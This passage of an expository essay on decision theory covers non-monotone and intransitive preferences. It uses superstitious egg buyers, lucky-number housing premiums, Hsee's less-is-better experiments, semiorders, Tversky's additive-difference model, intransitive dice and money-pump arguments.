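Suppose the true utilities of twelve, thirteen and fourteen eggs are the egg buyer's 12, 10.5 and 14. The model then predicts that buyers take twelve over thirteen 82% of the time, fourteen over thirteen 97% of the time, and fourteen over twelve 88% of the time. From these shares, an analyst can recover the gap between the utilities of twelve and thirteen eggs as the log odds of taking twelve, ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so she sets the utility of twelve eggs to 0 and finds −1.5 for thirteen and +2 for fourteen. She can get a lower value for thirteen than for twelve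 because the procedure doesn't require utility to rise with the number of eggs.

Now suppose the analyst assumes that more is better. She could make utility a straight line, βₙ = bn. If the experimenter offers each pair of cartons equally often, the best-fitting slope b is about 0.68. She could instead allow any curve that never falls, in which case the best fit gives twelve and thirteen the same utility. The table compares the predictions.

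| Model | Thirteen over twelve | Fourteen over thirteen | Fourteen over twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free coefficient for each count | 18% | 97% | 88% |
| Straight line | 66% | 66% | 79% |
| Any curve that never falls | 50% | 93% | 93% |

The straight line estimates that the thirteenth egg adds 0.68 in value when it actually subtracts 1.5, so it gets the direction of the preference wrong. The more flexible curve gives the thirteenth egg no value, which would lead an analyst to think the buyer merely needs eggs in pairs. Both models also distort the comparisons involving fourteen eggs. An analyst who trusted either model might attribute the remaining errors to careless buyers, even though the buyers' preferences are stable.

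Adding prices lets us express the dip in utility in dollars. If each dollar of price lowers utility by λ, the dislike of thirteen is worth 1.5/λ dollars. The experimenter would still need to offer whole cartons, since they could not detect the dip from purchases at a constant price per egg.

A model with a separate coefficient for each count can't predict how buyers would value a count that none of them was offered, and its estimates for rare counts are imprecise, as they were for house numbers ending in 13. A common compromise is a smooth curve with a separate term for the suspect number, βₙ = f(n) + δ × [n = 13]. That needs far fewer coefficients, but the analyst has to know which number to suspect.

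Pooling different buyers can also hide a dip. Suppose one buyer in five loses 1.5 units of utility from the thirteenth egg and the other four each gain 1. The thirteenth egg then adds 0.5 units on average, so the average shows no dip even though a fifth of the buyers have one. Similarly, the effect of an address ending in four did not show in Vancouver's citywide estimates and appeared only when neighbourhoods were analysed separately.

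### A taste for a number or a belief about it

An estimated dip shows that someone avoids a number, but not whether she does so from taste or from a belief about consequences. The belief version is

U(n) = v(n) − p(n)L,

where v(n) is the value of the items themselves, p(n) is the believed chance of a misfortune, and L is its cost in utility. With v(13) = 13, a 10% chance of losing 25 units gives the egg buyer the same utility of 10.5 as the earlier 1% chance of losing 250. So does no belief at all together with v(13) = 10.5.

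Choices among counts cannot separate these explanations. Take any U, and choose a rising v that is never below it and a cost L at least as large as the biggest gap between them. Then set

p(n) = (v(n) − U(n)) / L.

This is always between 0 and 1 and reproduces U exactly. Offering gambles over eggs does not help either, because their expected utility depends only on the values of U. The observer needs something that changes p or L without changing v.

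Insurance would distinguish the believer from the person who simply dislikes the number. If a policy covered the whole loss from the misfortune, L would fall to zero and the believer would accept thirteen eggs, while the other person would still take twelve. An experimenter could also offer a ticket that wins if something goes wrong. A believer should pay more for it when she holds thirteen eggs than when she holds twelve.

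New information would also show whether a preference rests on a belief or a taste, but people who hold the belief may never get any. Fortin and colleagues cite a model by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in which false beliefs are most likely to last when they concern events that people's own behaviour prevents. Someone who always avoids keeping thirteen eggs never learns that keeping them does no harm. Even people who lived at unlucky addresses would get little evidence, because fires and burglaries are rare. Licence plates would allow a better test, since researchers could compare crash rates.

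Asking people what they believe is not a fully reliable way to find out. *Conscious and Nonconscious Components of Superstitious Beliefs in Judgment and Decision Making* (Kramer and Block, 2008) found that superstition affected decisions only when the beliefs could operate nonconsciously. So a person might say that an unlucky number has no chance of bringing misfortune and still avoid it. Her avoidance would then look like a taste, although an unacknowledged belief may be causing it. Block and Kramer's work in Taiwan points towards belief. Consumers there expected a red rice cooker to perform better than a green one, apparently because red is a lucky colour.

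A house buyer may want a lucky address without having the taste or the belief herself, either to impress other people or because she expects to sell to someone who cares about it. *Superstition, Conspicuous Spending, and Housing Market* (Jia He, Haoming Liu and colleagues, 2020) tried to separate these motives in Singapore. The National University of Singapore's *Superstition, Conspicuous Spending, and the Housing Market* (2022) reports the paper's price estimates as a 1.3% discount for very unlucky addresses and a 1.9% premium for very lucky ones. Discounts for unlucky addresses appeared only in buildings where at least 80% of buyers were Chinese.

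The economists used the lunar calendar to isolate superstition. Tradition advises against major financial decisions on certain days, and they found fewer housing transactions on those days. People who did buy on those days also had weaker demand for lucky addresses. This would make sense if the most superstitious buyers stay away on unlucky days and the remaining buyers care less about luck of any kind. If people wanted lucky addresses only for display or resale, demand for them should not depend on whether the date of purchase is unlucky.

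The calendar test separates superstition from other motives, but it does not separate belief from taste. Buyers would avoid unlucky days and numbers whether they feared misfortune or merely felt uncomfortable with them.

*Superstition, Conspicuous Spending, and Housing Markets* (Agarwal, He and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, looked at buyers' personal characteristics. People who had been in more traffic accidents had a stronger preference for lucky addresses. Bad experiences may make people think further misfortune is more likely, which would favour the belief version. But this is only a correlation, and superstitious people may differ from others in ways that also affect their driving. Buyers with Western names and senior public-sector employees had a weaker preference. Agarwal, He and colleagues count this as evidence of both superstition and conspicuous spending, so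 it doesn't help tell them apart.

The best evidence that people buy lucky addresses to display wealth is that the premium varies with the type of home. In Singapore it was significantly higher for large flats and those on top floors, which are signs of their owners' wealth. In Vancouver neighbourhoods with more Chinese residents, Fortin and colleagues found that a house number ending in eight added about 9% at the 85th percentile of sale prices, against 1.2% at the median. However, it also added 3.5% at the 5th percentile, and display does not easily explain why the premium was larger for cheap houses than for mid-priced ones.

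Resale also matters. Jia He and colleagues found that informed buyers in Singapore might pay a premium for a lucky address even if they had little superstition or interest in display, while uninformed buyers were unlikely to. NUS suggests that the informed buyers expect to sell later to people who do care. In Vancouver, outside the more Chinese neighbourhoods, the digit effects appeared in repeat sales, where a final four lowered a house's price by 4.5% more than in first sales and a final eight raised it by 2.8% more. Fortin and colleagues take this as a sign of speculation, although they did not know who the buyers were. They also report that an earlier study of new flats in Singapore, by Liu and Wong, found no significant difference between investors and speculators.

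A buyer who pays extra for an eight because she expects to resell it has an ordinary preference for more money, and the amount she pays depends on what she thinks other people want. Eggs and tennis balls are better for studying a person's own attitude to numbers, because few people buy them to resell or display.

### Smaller sets that win only on their own

People sometimes pay more for fewer items even when superstition plays no part. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so 31 of its 40 pieces were intact. A buyer who threw away the broken pieces would still have everything in the smaller set and seven more intact pieces.

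Some students saw only one of the sets and stated the most they would pay for it. Others saw both sets and did the same for each. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls the first method separate evaluation and the second joint evaluation.

| Average price offered | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
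| Students who saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Students who saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Students who saw only one of the sets offered over $9 more for the smaller set than for the larger one, while those who saw both offered about $2 more for the larger. Most of the reversal came from offers for the larger set, which were almost $9 higher when students also saw the smaller one.

Hsee attributes this to how easy each feature is to judge. Someone who sees only one set doesn't know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but can see at once that nine broken pieces are bad. Placing the sets side by side makes the number of usable pieces easy to compare, and the broken ones matter less. He found the same pattern with ice cream. Students who saw only seven ounces overflowing a small cup offered $2.26, while those who saw only eight ounces in an underfilled large cup offered $1.66. Students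 who saw both offered $1.56 for the seven ounces and $1.85 for the eight.

A replication found stronger evidence that people prefer the smaller option in separate evaluation than that they prefer the larger one in joint evaluation. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) reported it in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. According to an abstract for a 2025 meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, the replication had 403 participants, and people again favoured the smaller option in separate evaluation in every study. The difference was 0.76 standard deviations for the dinner sets, compared with 0.97 in the original, and 0.32 for the ice cream, compared with 0.74.

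Students naming hypothetical prices had no money at stake, so List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, studied the question in a real market for sports cards, where people bid their own money. Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, describe his experiment and extend it. The smaller bundle had ten baseball cards with a book value of about $15. The larger had the same ten plus three in poor condition, for a book value of about $18. A randomly drawn bid set the auction price, and everyone who had bid more bought the cards at that price. A buyer's own bid therefore didn't affect the price she paid, so bidders did best to bid what the cards were worth to them.

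In List's original experiment, bidders could see a professional grader's rating of every card. Ordinary collectors who saw only one of the bundles bid an average of $4.85 for the ten cards and $3.06 for the thirteen. Alevy and colleagues removed the grades in their extension.

| Average bid, ungraded cards | Ten cards | Thirteen cards |
|---|---|---|
| Collectors who saw one bundle | $4.05 | $1.82 |
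| Collectors who saw both | $2.89 | $3.32 |
| Dealers who saw one bundle | $3.52 | $3.36 |
| Dealers who saw both | $3.21 | $3.48 |

Three extra cards cut the average collector's bid by more than half when collectors evaluated the bundles separately, but raised it when they evaluated them together. Dealers' bids changed much less, and did not differ significantly between the two bundles in separate evaluation. Dealers presumably already have a standard of comparison, so they don't need to see the other bundle to know what thirteen cards are worth.

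Some of the collectors' behaviour may be reasonable, because three bad cards could be a sign that the seller's other cards are also worse than they look. That inference would explain why the gap in separate evaluation was wider without grades, and why collectors bid less for the ten cards when they were shown beside the bad ones. It would not explain why collectors bid more for the thirteen cards when they could also see the ten-card bundle, since they could see the bad cards both times. Alevy and colleagues make a similar point about List's graded cards, where bidders had the same information on quality whether they saw one bundle or both.

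Adding something of lower quality doesn't always reduce what people offer. Alevy and colleagues also asked people in Maryland whether they would contribute a fixed sum to clean up 500 acres of wetland, or those 500 acres and part of the pollution on another 50. They asked a parallel question about preserving farmland. When respondents saw only one programme, slightly fewer agreed to pay for the larger, but the difference was not significant. When respondents saw both, those who contributed tended to choose the larger. Respondents who saw only the larger programme seem to have overlooked the extra 50 acres rather than disliked them.

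These results do not establish that anyone has a non-monotone preference. In separate evaluation, different students priced the small and large dinner sets, so none of them turned down the larger set for the smaller. Hsee says that, strictly speaking, nobody violated the principle of choosing the better option, because participants did not know there was another option. The egg buyer, by contrast, takes the carton of twelve when she can see the carton of thirteen in front of her.

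A utility function can represent either row of the dinnerware table, but no single function of the set's contents can represent both, because a larger set ranks below a smaller one only in the first row. An analyst who collected only separate prices and gave every set its own coefficient would estimate this dip accurately but predict the wrong choice in a shop that displayed both sets. To represent both rows, she would have to include the way of asking in the description of the option, or estimate a separate utility function for each way of asking.

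The separate prices are not necessarily mistakes. Hsee points out that people usually consume things without the alternative in view, so separate evaluation may predict their enjoyment better than a comparison does. If so, a shopper could correctly judge that the larger dinner set has more usable pieces, take it home, and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the smaller one.

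## How preferences come to run in a circle

Preferences cannot run in a circle if an agent values each option without looking at the alternatives and always takes the one with the higher value. Hsee's students let comparison affect their prices, offering more for the larger dinner set when they could see the smaller one beside it. Those prices formed no cycle, but cycles can arise when an agent's choice between two options depends on how they compare and not just on what each is worth alone.

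### A superstition about differences

Imagine a man who likes eggs and has an unusual superstition. He takes the larger of two cartons unless they differ by exactly four eggs, in which case he thinks the larger one is unlucky and takes the smaller. If he can have one egg or three, he takes three. If he can have three or five, he takes five. But if he can have one or five, he takes one. So

3 ≻ 1, 5 ≻ 3 and 1 ≻ 5.

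His strict preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. If someone offers him all three cartons, his rule gives him no way to choose, because for each carton there is another he would rather have.

He differs from a woman who dislikes holding four eggs, although both are superstitious about the number four and both sometimes take fewer eggs when they could have more. Like the buyer who avoids thirteen, she has a utility function, such as u(n) = n for every count except four, with u(4) = 2.5. She can allow for her superstition by lowering the utility of that one count, but his depends on which two counts he is comparing. For him, five eggs are fine beside three but unlucky beside one, so no single utility for five eggs can be right in both comparisons.

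A superstition about any one difference, not just four, leads to a cycle once he faces enough different counts. Suppose his choice between two cartons depends only on the difference between their counts, and he never regards different counts as equally good. If he takes the larger carton when the difference is one, then 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1, and transitivity requires him to prefer five to one. The same reasoning covers every other difference, because any difference is a series of steps of one. If he takes the smaller carton when the difference is one, transitivity requires him to take the smaller carton always. The only transitive rules of this kind are therefore "always more" and "always fewer". If no carton held more than three eggs, he would never meet a difference of four and his preferences would be transitive.

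With a milder superstition, he might be indifferent between counts that differ by four. He would then prefer five eggs to three and three to one, but be indifferent between five and one. His strict preferences would still not be transitive, but they would no longer form a cycle, because each favours the larger count. The number of eggs would therefore work as a one-way score.

### Differences too small to notice

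Even when strict preferences are transitive, indifference may not be. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed a theory for people who cannot tell similar options apart. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's best-known example. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup 0 has one cube of sugar, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 has five. The drinker cannot taste a hundredth of a cube, so he is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but he prefers cup 0.

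One can represent his preferences with a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ greater than zero:

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Suppose a person is indifferent between two options whenever their utilities differ by δ or less. If cup i has utility −i and δ is 50, which corresponds to half a cube of sugar, the person is indifferent between cup 0 and cup 40, and between cup 40 and cup 80, but prefers cup 0 to cup 80. Indifference is therefore not transitive, but strict preference is. If u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(y) > u(z) + δ, then u(x) > u(z) + 2δ, so the difference between x and z exceeds δ and the person prefers x to z.

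Preferences of this kind are called semiorders. The logician Dana Scott and the philosopher Patrick Suppes defined them by three conditions, which must hold for any options w, x, y and z:

1. The agent never strictly prefers an option to itself.
2. If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
3. If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

They proved that, when there are finitely many options, a preference meets these conditions if and only if some utility function represents it with a fixed threshold. A threshold guarantees the last two conditions. In the second, u(w) − u(x) and u(y) − u(z) add up to more than 2δ. The differences u(w) − u(z) and u(y) − u(x) have the same sum, so at least one of them must exceed δ. In the third, u(w) and u(y) are more than 2δ apart, so u(z) cannot be within δ of both.

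Fishburn's funder, whose ideal is $1,000, prefers $955 to $950 but is unsure how either compares with $1,080. If he also prefers $950 to $945 and is unsure how $945 compares with $1,080, he violates the third condition, because $1,080 is neither clearly worse than $955 nor clearly better than $945. No fixed threshold can produce this pattern. It arises because he discriminates more finely between sums on the same side of his ideal than between sums on opposite sides.

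A threshold that changes steadily with the size of the stimulus is less of a problem, and Luce allowed the just noticeable difference to depend on the level of utility. According to Weber's law (1834), the smallest difference that people notice is proportional to the size of the stimulus. Suppose the drinker can tell that one cup is sweeter than another only if it has over 10% more sugar. Then x grams tastes sweeter to him than y grams when x > 1.1y, which is the same as ln x > ln y + ln 1.1, so the threshold is fixed on a logarithmic scale.

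A threshold also makes utility less arbitrary. An ordinary ranking lets the analyst stretch any part of the utility scale, but with a threshold δ, two options that the agent can only just tell apart must differ in utility by about δ. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* notes that this makes utility functions almost unique, and treats the standard model, in which indifference is transitive, as an idealisation with a threshold of zero.

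### A second criterion for close calls

The coffee drinker is indifferent when he cannot taste a difference. If he settled those cases by another criterion, his strict preferences could form a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a rule of this kind, which he called a lexicographic semiorder. The agent compares two options on the criterion that matters most to her. If they differ by more than a threshold, she takes the one that is better on that criterion. Otherwise she takes the one that is better on a second criterion.

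Tversky's example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience, but knows that intelligence tests are not perfectly reliable. If two candidates' IQ scores differ by three points or less, he therefore chooses the more experienced one. Suppose Xavier, Yvonne and Zoe have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. He prefers Xavier to Yvonne and Yvonne to Zoe on experience, since the scores in each pair are only three points apart. But Zoe's score is six points above Xavier's, so he prefers Zoe to Xavier.

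If he fills the post by comparing two candidates and then comparing the winner with the third, who gets the job depends on which two he compares first. He hires Zoe if he starts with Xavier and Yvonne, Xavier if he starts with Yvonne and Zoe, and Yvonne if he starts with Xavier and Zoe.

Tversky also designed five gambles that would expose anyone who chose by this rule. Each pays a sum of money with some probability and nothing otherwise.

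| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Consider an agent who looks first at the chance of winning, ignores differences of up to 2/24, and then goes by the payoff. Gambles one or two rows apart seem equally likely to win, so she takes the one that pays more. She prefers a to b and c, b to c and d, c to d and e, and d to e. When gambles are three or four rows apart, she notices the difference in probability and takes the safer one, so she prefers d to a, and e to both a and b. Her preferences therefore include the cycle

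a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a.

Her preferences form a cycle only if her threshold is at least 1/24 and less than 4/24, so that she ignores the difference in probability between neighbouring gambles but not the difference between a and e. If she noticed every difference, she would rank the gambles e, d, c, b, a, which is an ordinary lexicographic order and therefore transitive. If she ignored differences of up to 4/24, she would always go by the payoff and rank them a, b, c, d, e.

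Tversky made the steps easy to overlook by printing the payoffs as numbers but showing each probability as the black part of a disc. Several of his subjects did choose in roughly this way. He thought the same thing happened outside the laboratory. A man intends to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. So does another $47 for a good radio, and then $64 for power brakes. With every accessory, the car costs $2,593, and he may now prefer the simplest version, because the accessories together are not worth $504 to him.

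### Criteria that vote

An agent with several criteria might instead weight them equally and choose the option that is better on most of them. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners, whom Fishburn describes as follows.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
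| z | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

Partner x is more intelligent and richer than y, y is more intelligent and better looking than z, and z is better looking and richer than x. A student who prefers whichever partner is better on two of the three attributes therefore prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. This cycle requires no threshold and can arise even when she perceives every difference perfectly.

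Her rankings of the partners on the three attributes are like the rankings of three voters: x, y, z on intelligence; y, z, x on looks; and z, x, y on wealth. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among real voters in 1785, and Fishburn suggests that the study of cycles in decision theory may have begun with it. Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Roughly, any reasonable rule that compares two candidates using only each voter's ranking of those two will produce intransitive results for some groups of voters.

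Unlike Arrow's voters, a single person can avoid a cycle by considering how much better one partner is than another on each attribute, not only which is better. If she scores each partner for intelligence, looks and wealth and prefers the one with the higher total, her preferences are transitive. Considering the size of the differences does not guarantee transitivity, however, because the result depends on how she combines them.

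### Adding up advantages

Tversky described a general model of such comparisons, the additive-difference model. Let uᵢ(x) be the value of option x on criterion i. The agent takes the difference between two options on each criterion, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage with a function φᵢ, and adds up the results. She prefers x to y exactly when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

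Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, so a larger difference counts for more. It also satisfies φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so a difference counts equally whichever option it favours.

Several of the earlier rules are extreme cases. In the lexicographic semiorder, φ₁ is almost flat for differences below the threshold and very steep beyond it. In the majority rule, every φᵢ jumps almost at once to the same height, so a slight advantage in looks counts as much as a large one. If every φᵢ is a straight line through zero, the agent in effect adds up scores, and her preferences are transitive.

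An example from Fishburn illustrates the role of φ. An agent can choose among four acts, and each act's prize depends on which of four equally likely states of the world occurs.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| g | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| h | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| k | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

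Every act gives the same chance of each prize, so someone who considered only the prizes and their probabilities would be indifferent among all four. But f pays $1,000 more than g in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. The same is true of g compared with h, h with k, and k with f. If the agent treats each state as a criterion and applies the same φ to the difference in dollars, all four comparisons give

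3φ(1,000) − φ(3,000).

If φ is linear, the sum is zero and she is indifferent. If a difference of $3,000 counts for less than three times as much as a difference of $1,000, the sum is positive and she prefers f to g, g to h, h to k and k to f. If it counts for more than three times as much, the sum is negative and the cycle is reversed. Regret theory, which Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) class as a version of the additive-difference model, can produce the reversed cycle because people may mind missing a large gain disproportionately.

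The agent in this example uses all the information she has and overlooks nothing. Her preferences form a cycle only because φ is curved. Three criteria are enough for the same effect. Suppose she applies the same φ to each of them, and take any three levels p > q > r. Let the options be

x = (p, q, r), y = (q, r, p) and z = (r, p, q).

Write a for p − q and b for q − r. Compared with y, x is ahead by a on the first criterion and by b on the second, and behind by a + b on the third. The comparisons of y with z and of z with x involve the same three differences in another order. All three sums therefore equal

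φ(a) + φ(b) − φ(a + b),

and unless this is zero, her preferences form a cycle in one direction or the other. To avoid every such cycle, she needs φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b) for all a and b, and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines.

Tversky proved the general result, which also covers functions that differ from one criterion to another. With three or more criteria, the additive-difference model is transitive if and only if every φᵢ is linear. With one criterion, it is always transitive. With two, the functions may be curved as long as they are the same apart from a change of unit, φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t. If the agent applies one increasing φ to two differences a and b, then φ(a) + φ(b) is positive exactly when φ(a) > φ(−b), which happens exactly when a > −b, so adding a and b directly gives the same preference.

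This makes intransitivity seem less unusual than the lexicographic semiorder alone would suggest, since there is no obvious reason for people's φ functions to be perfectly straight. But the theorem implies only that a curved function leads to a violation somewhere among the possible options. An agent may never meet three options that reveal it, and Tversky thought that an observer who did not know the shape of the functions might find it very hard to construct such options.

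He also gave reasons why people might compare options one criterion at a time. It is easier to judge how much more intelligent one candidate is than another than to weigh intelligence against emotional stability, because the first comparison uses a single unit. A house buyer can let a better location cancel out a less attractive style, and then ask only whether the larger house is worth the extra money. Presentation also matters. Voters are more likely to form an overall view of each candidate if the candidates appear separately and each goes through all the issues. If a debate takes the issues in turn, voters are more likely to compare the candidates on each issue and add up the differences.

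### The option most likely to win

Some cycles arise from simple games of chance. Take three dice, each with three equally likely faces:

A = {2, 4, 9}, B = {1, 6, 8} and C = {3, 5, 7}.

Rolling A against B has nine equally likely results. The 9 beats all three faces of B, while the 4 and the 2 each beat only the 1, so A wins with probability 5/9. B also beats C with probability 5/9, because the 8 beats all three faces of C and the 6 beats two. And C beats A with probability 5/9, because the 7 and the 5 each beat the 4 and the 2, and the 3 beats the 2.

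Whether this gives a player cyclic preferences depends on what she wants. All three dice have an average roll of 5, so if she receives a dollar for each point and cares only about the average, she is indifferent among them. If she receives a fixed prize for the higher roll, she should choose A against B, B against C, and C against A. If her opponent picks a die first and she follows this cycle when picking from the other two, she wins five times out of nine, whichever die the opponent picks. If she instead always took the highest available die in a fixed ranking, the opponent could pick the die that beats her favourite, and she would lose five times out of nine.

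This is a case of the Steinhaus-Trybuła paradox, described in 1959. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) explains that the paradox was first applied to the strength of steel bars. When bars are chosen at random, a bar of kind A may usually be stronger than one of kind B, a bar of kind B usually stronger than one of kind C, and a bar of kind C usually stronger than one of kind A.

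*The voting paradox with a single voter*, by David Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy, also describes a financial version, in which a fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most over the next year. The returns on the three portfolios are independent of one another.

| Portfolio | Return |
|---|---|
| Likely | $4 million with probability 2/3, otherwise $1 million |
| Sure | $3 million for certain |
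| Long shot | $5 million with probability 1/3, otherwise $2 million |

Each portfolio has an expected return of $3 million. The likely portfolio beats the sure one with probability 2/3, and the sure one beats the long shot with probability 2/3. But the long shot beats the likely portfolio with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, because it wins whenever it returns $5 million, and also when it returns $2 million and the likely portfolio returns only $1 million. A broker who relied on transitivity to choose the likely portfolio over the long shot would reduce her chance of the reward from 5/9 to 4/9.

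The same portfolios show how strong the paradox can be. Replace the probability 2/3 by p and 1/3 by 1 − p. The likely portfolio then beats the sure one with probability p, and the sure one beats the long shot with probability p. The long shot beats the likely portfolio with probability (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p². All three probabilities are equal when p = 1 − p², which gives

p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%.

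Steinhaus and Trybuła proved that, for any three independent options, the smallest of the three probabilities never exceeds this number. Dice with three equally likely faces can reach at most 5/9, because their probabilities are multiples of 1/9.

Choosing the more likely winner is a form of majority rule. Three dice can land in 27 equally likely ways, and A beats B in 15 of them. Each of the 27 results counts as one vote, however large the difference between the rolls, which is why Butler and Pogrebna describe the rule as an extreme additive-difference model.

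The statisticians Colin Blyth and John Pratt disagreed in 1972 about whether it is reasonable to prefer the probable winner. Butler and Pogrebna agree with Blyth that it can be. They point out that businesses reward people for outperforming others, and that no standard utility theory comes with a warning that it excludes such people. This defends the broker well, because she gets the same reward whether she wins by a dollar or by a million. It would not justify the same rule for an investor who keeps the returns. He would have to give up a certain $3 million for a 2/3 chance of $3,000,001 and a 1/3 chance of nothing, because the gamble would probably pay more.

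The broker's cycle also depends on her having only one rival. If three brokers compete and each holds a different portfolio, the likely portfolio earns the most with probability 4/9, the long shot with probability 3/9 and the sure one with probability 2/9. The likely portfolio is then clearly her best choice, even though the long shot would beat it if only those two competed.

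## Whether cyclic preferences are irrational

The man who thinks a difference of four eggs is unlucky prefers three eggs to one, five to three, and one to five. Suppose he has one egg, and a dealer offers him trades at a cent each. He pays a cent to swap one egg for three, another to swap three for five, and another to swap five for one. He then has one egg again but is three cents poorer, and the dealer can start over. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Many of them think it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, but the argument relies on five assumptions:

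1. Each of his preferences is worth a small payment to him.
2. He trades whenever he prefers what he would get to what he has.
3. He does not look ahead to later offers.
4. His preferences stay the same throughout.
5. Ending up with the same egg and less money is a defect by his own standards.

### Why the buyer who avoids thirteen is safe

A dealer cannot profit by leading the egg buyer who avoids thirteen through a cycle of trades. Her utilities for twelve, thirteen and fourteen eggs are 12, 10.5 and 14, and a dollar is worth one unit to her. She would pay up to $1.50 to go from thirteen eggs to twelve, and up to $2 to go from twelve to fourteen. But the dealer would have to pay her at least $3.50 to go from fourteen back to thirteen, which is the most he could earn from the other two trades.

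The same holds for any series of trades that returns her to her starting point. Suppose she goes from x₁ to x₂, from x₂ to x₃, and so on up to xₖ, and then back to x₁. Let pᵢ be the price she pays when she gives up xᵢ, with a negative price if the dealer pays her. She accepts each trade only if her gain in utility is at least the price:

u(x₂) − u(x₁) ≥ p₁, u(x₃) − u(x₂) ≥ p₂, …, u(x₁) − u(xₖ) ≥ pₖ.

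When we add up these inequalities, the left side is zero, because every utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The prices therefore add up to zero or less, and the dealer makes no profit.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of u, so it still holds if u dips at thirteen eggs. The conclusion also holds if a dollar becomes more valuable to her as she gets poorer. In that case, let U(x, m) be her utility for x eggs and m dollars. She accepts no trade that lowers U, and U is lower when she has the same eggs and less money, so no series of trades she accepts can leave her with the same eggs and less money.

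The proof does not protect the man with cyclic preferences, because he has no utility function.

### Seeing the trades coming

In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that someone who can see where a series of trades leads need not accept them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, accept that this defeats the simple money pump. Being exploited by someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality, so a money pump can show that cyclic preferences are irrational only if the person who holds them knows all the offers in advance.

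Suppose he does know them, the last trade costs a cent and the others are free, and the trading ends if he refuses an offer. He can use backward induction, working out what he would do at the end and reasoning back from there. If he had five eggs, he would pay a cent to swap them for one. Swapping three eggs for five would therefore leave him with one egg and a cent less, and he would rather keep the three. So he swaps his one egg for three and stops, having paid nothing.

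In 2000 Włodek Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even on someone who takes later offers into account. A dealer makes three offers in all, repeating an offer if the person refuses it. At the last offer, the person has no later ones to consider, so they choose whichever option they prefer.

| His first two answers | Eggs he then has | Last offer | He ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | 5 | 1 egg, for a cent | 1 egg, less a cent |
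| Accept, refuse | 3 | 5 eggs | 5 eggs |
| Refuse, accept | 3 | 5 eggs | 5 eggs |
| Refuse, refuse | 1 | 3 eggs | 3 eggs |

If he accepts the first offer, he then chooses between one egg less a cent and five eggs. He prefers the one egg, so he accepts again. If he refuses the first offer, he then chooses between five eggs and three, so he accepts and gets five. At the first offer, he is therefore choosing between one egg less a cent and five eggs. He prefers the one egg, so he accepts, and he ends up with the egg he started with and a cent poorer.

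This argument requires him to trust that he would choose sensibly even after making a mistake. Suppose he believes that if he accepted the first offer, he would foolishly refuse the others and be left with three eggs. If refusing the first offer would still lead to five, he should refuse it. He expects to act foolishly only after choosing badly, and it is hard to see why that expectation would be irrational.

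Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore designed a money pump in which he again starts with one egg, but the trading ends as soon as he accepts an offer.

| Offer | If he accepts, he ends with | If he refuses, he expects to end with |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a cent to end the trading | 1 egg, less a cent | 5 eggs |
| Swap one egg for five | 5 eggs | 3 eggs |
| Swap one egg for three | 3 eggs | 1 egg |

In each row he prefers the result of accepting, so he pays a cent at once to keep an egg that was already his. Here he needs to trust his future choices only as long as he has made no mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay the cent. He would then face the swap for five eggs, still trusting his future choices. If it were rational to refuse that too, he would expect to end with three eggs, but he prefers five, so refusing would not be rational. He would therefore take the five eggs. But he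 prefers one egg less a cent to five eggs, so refusing to pay the cent was not rational.

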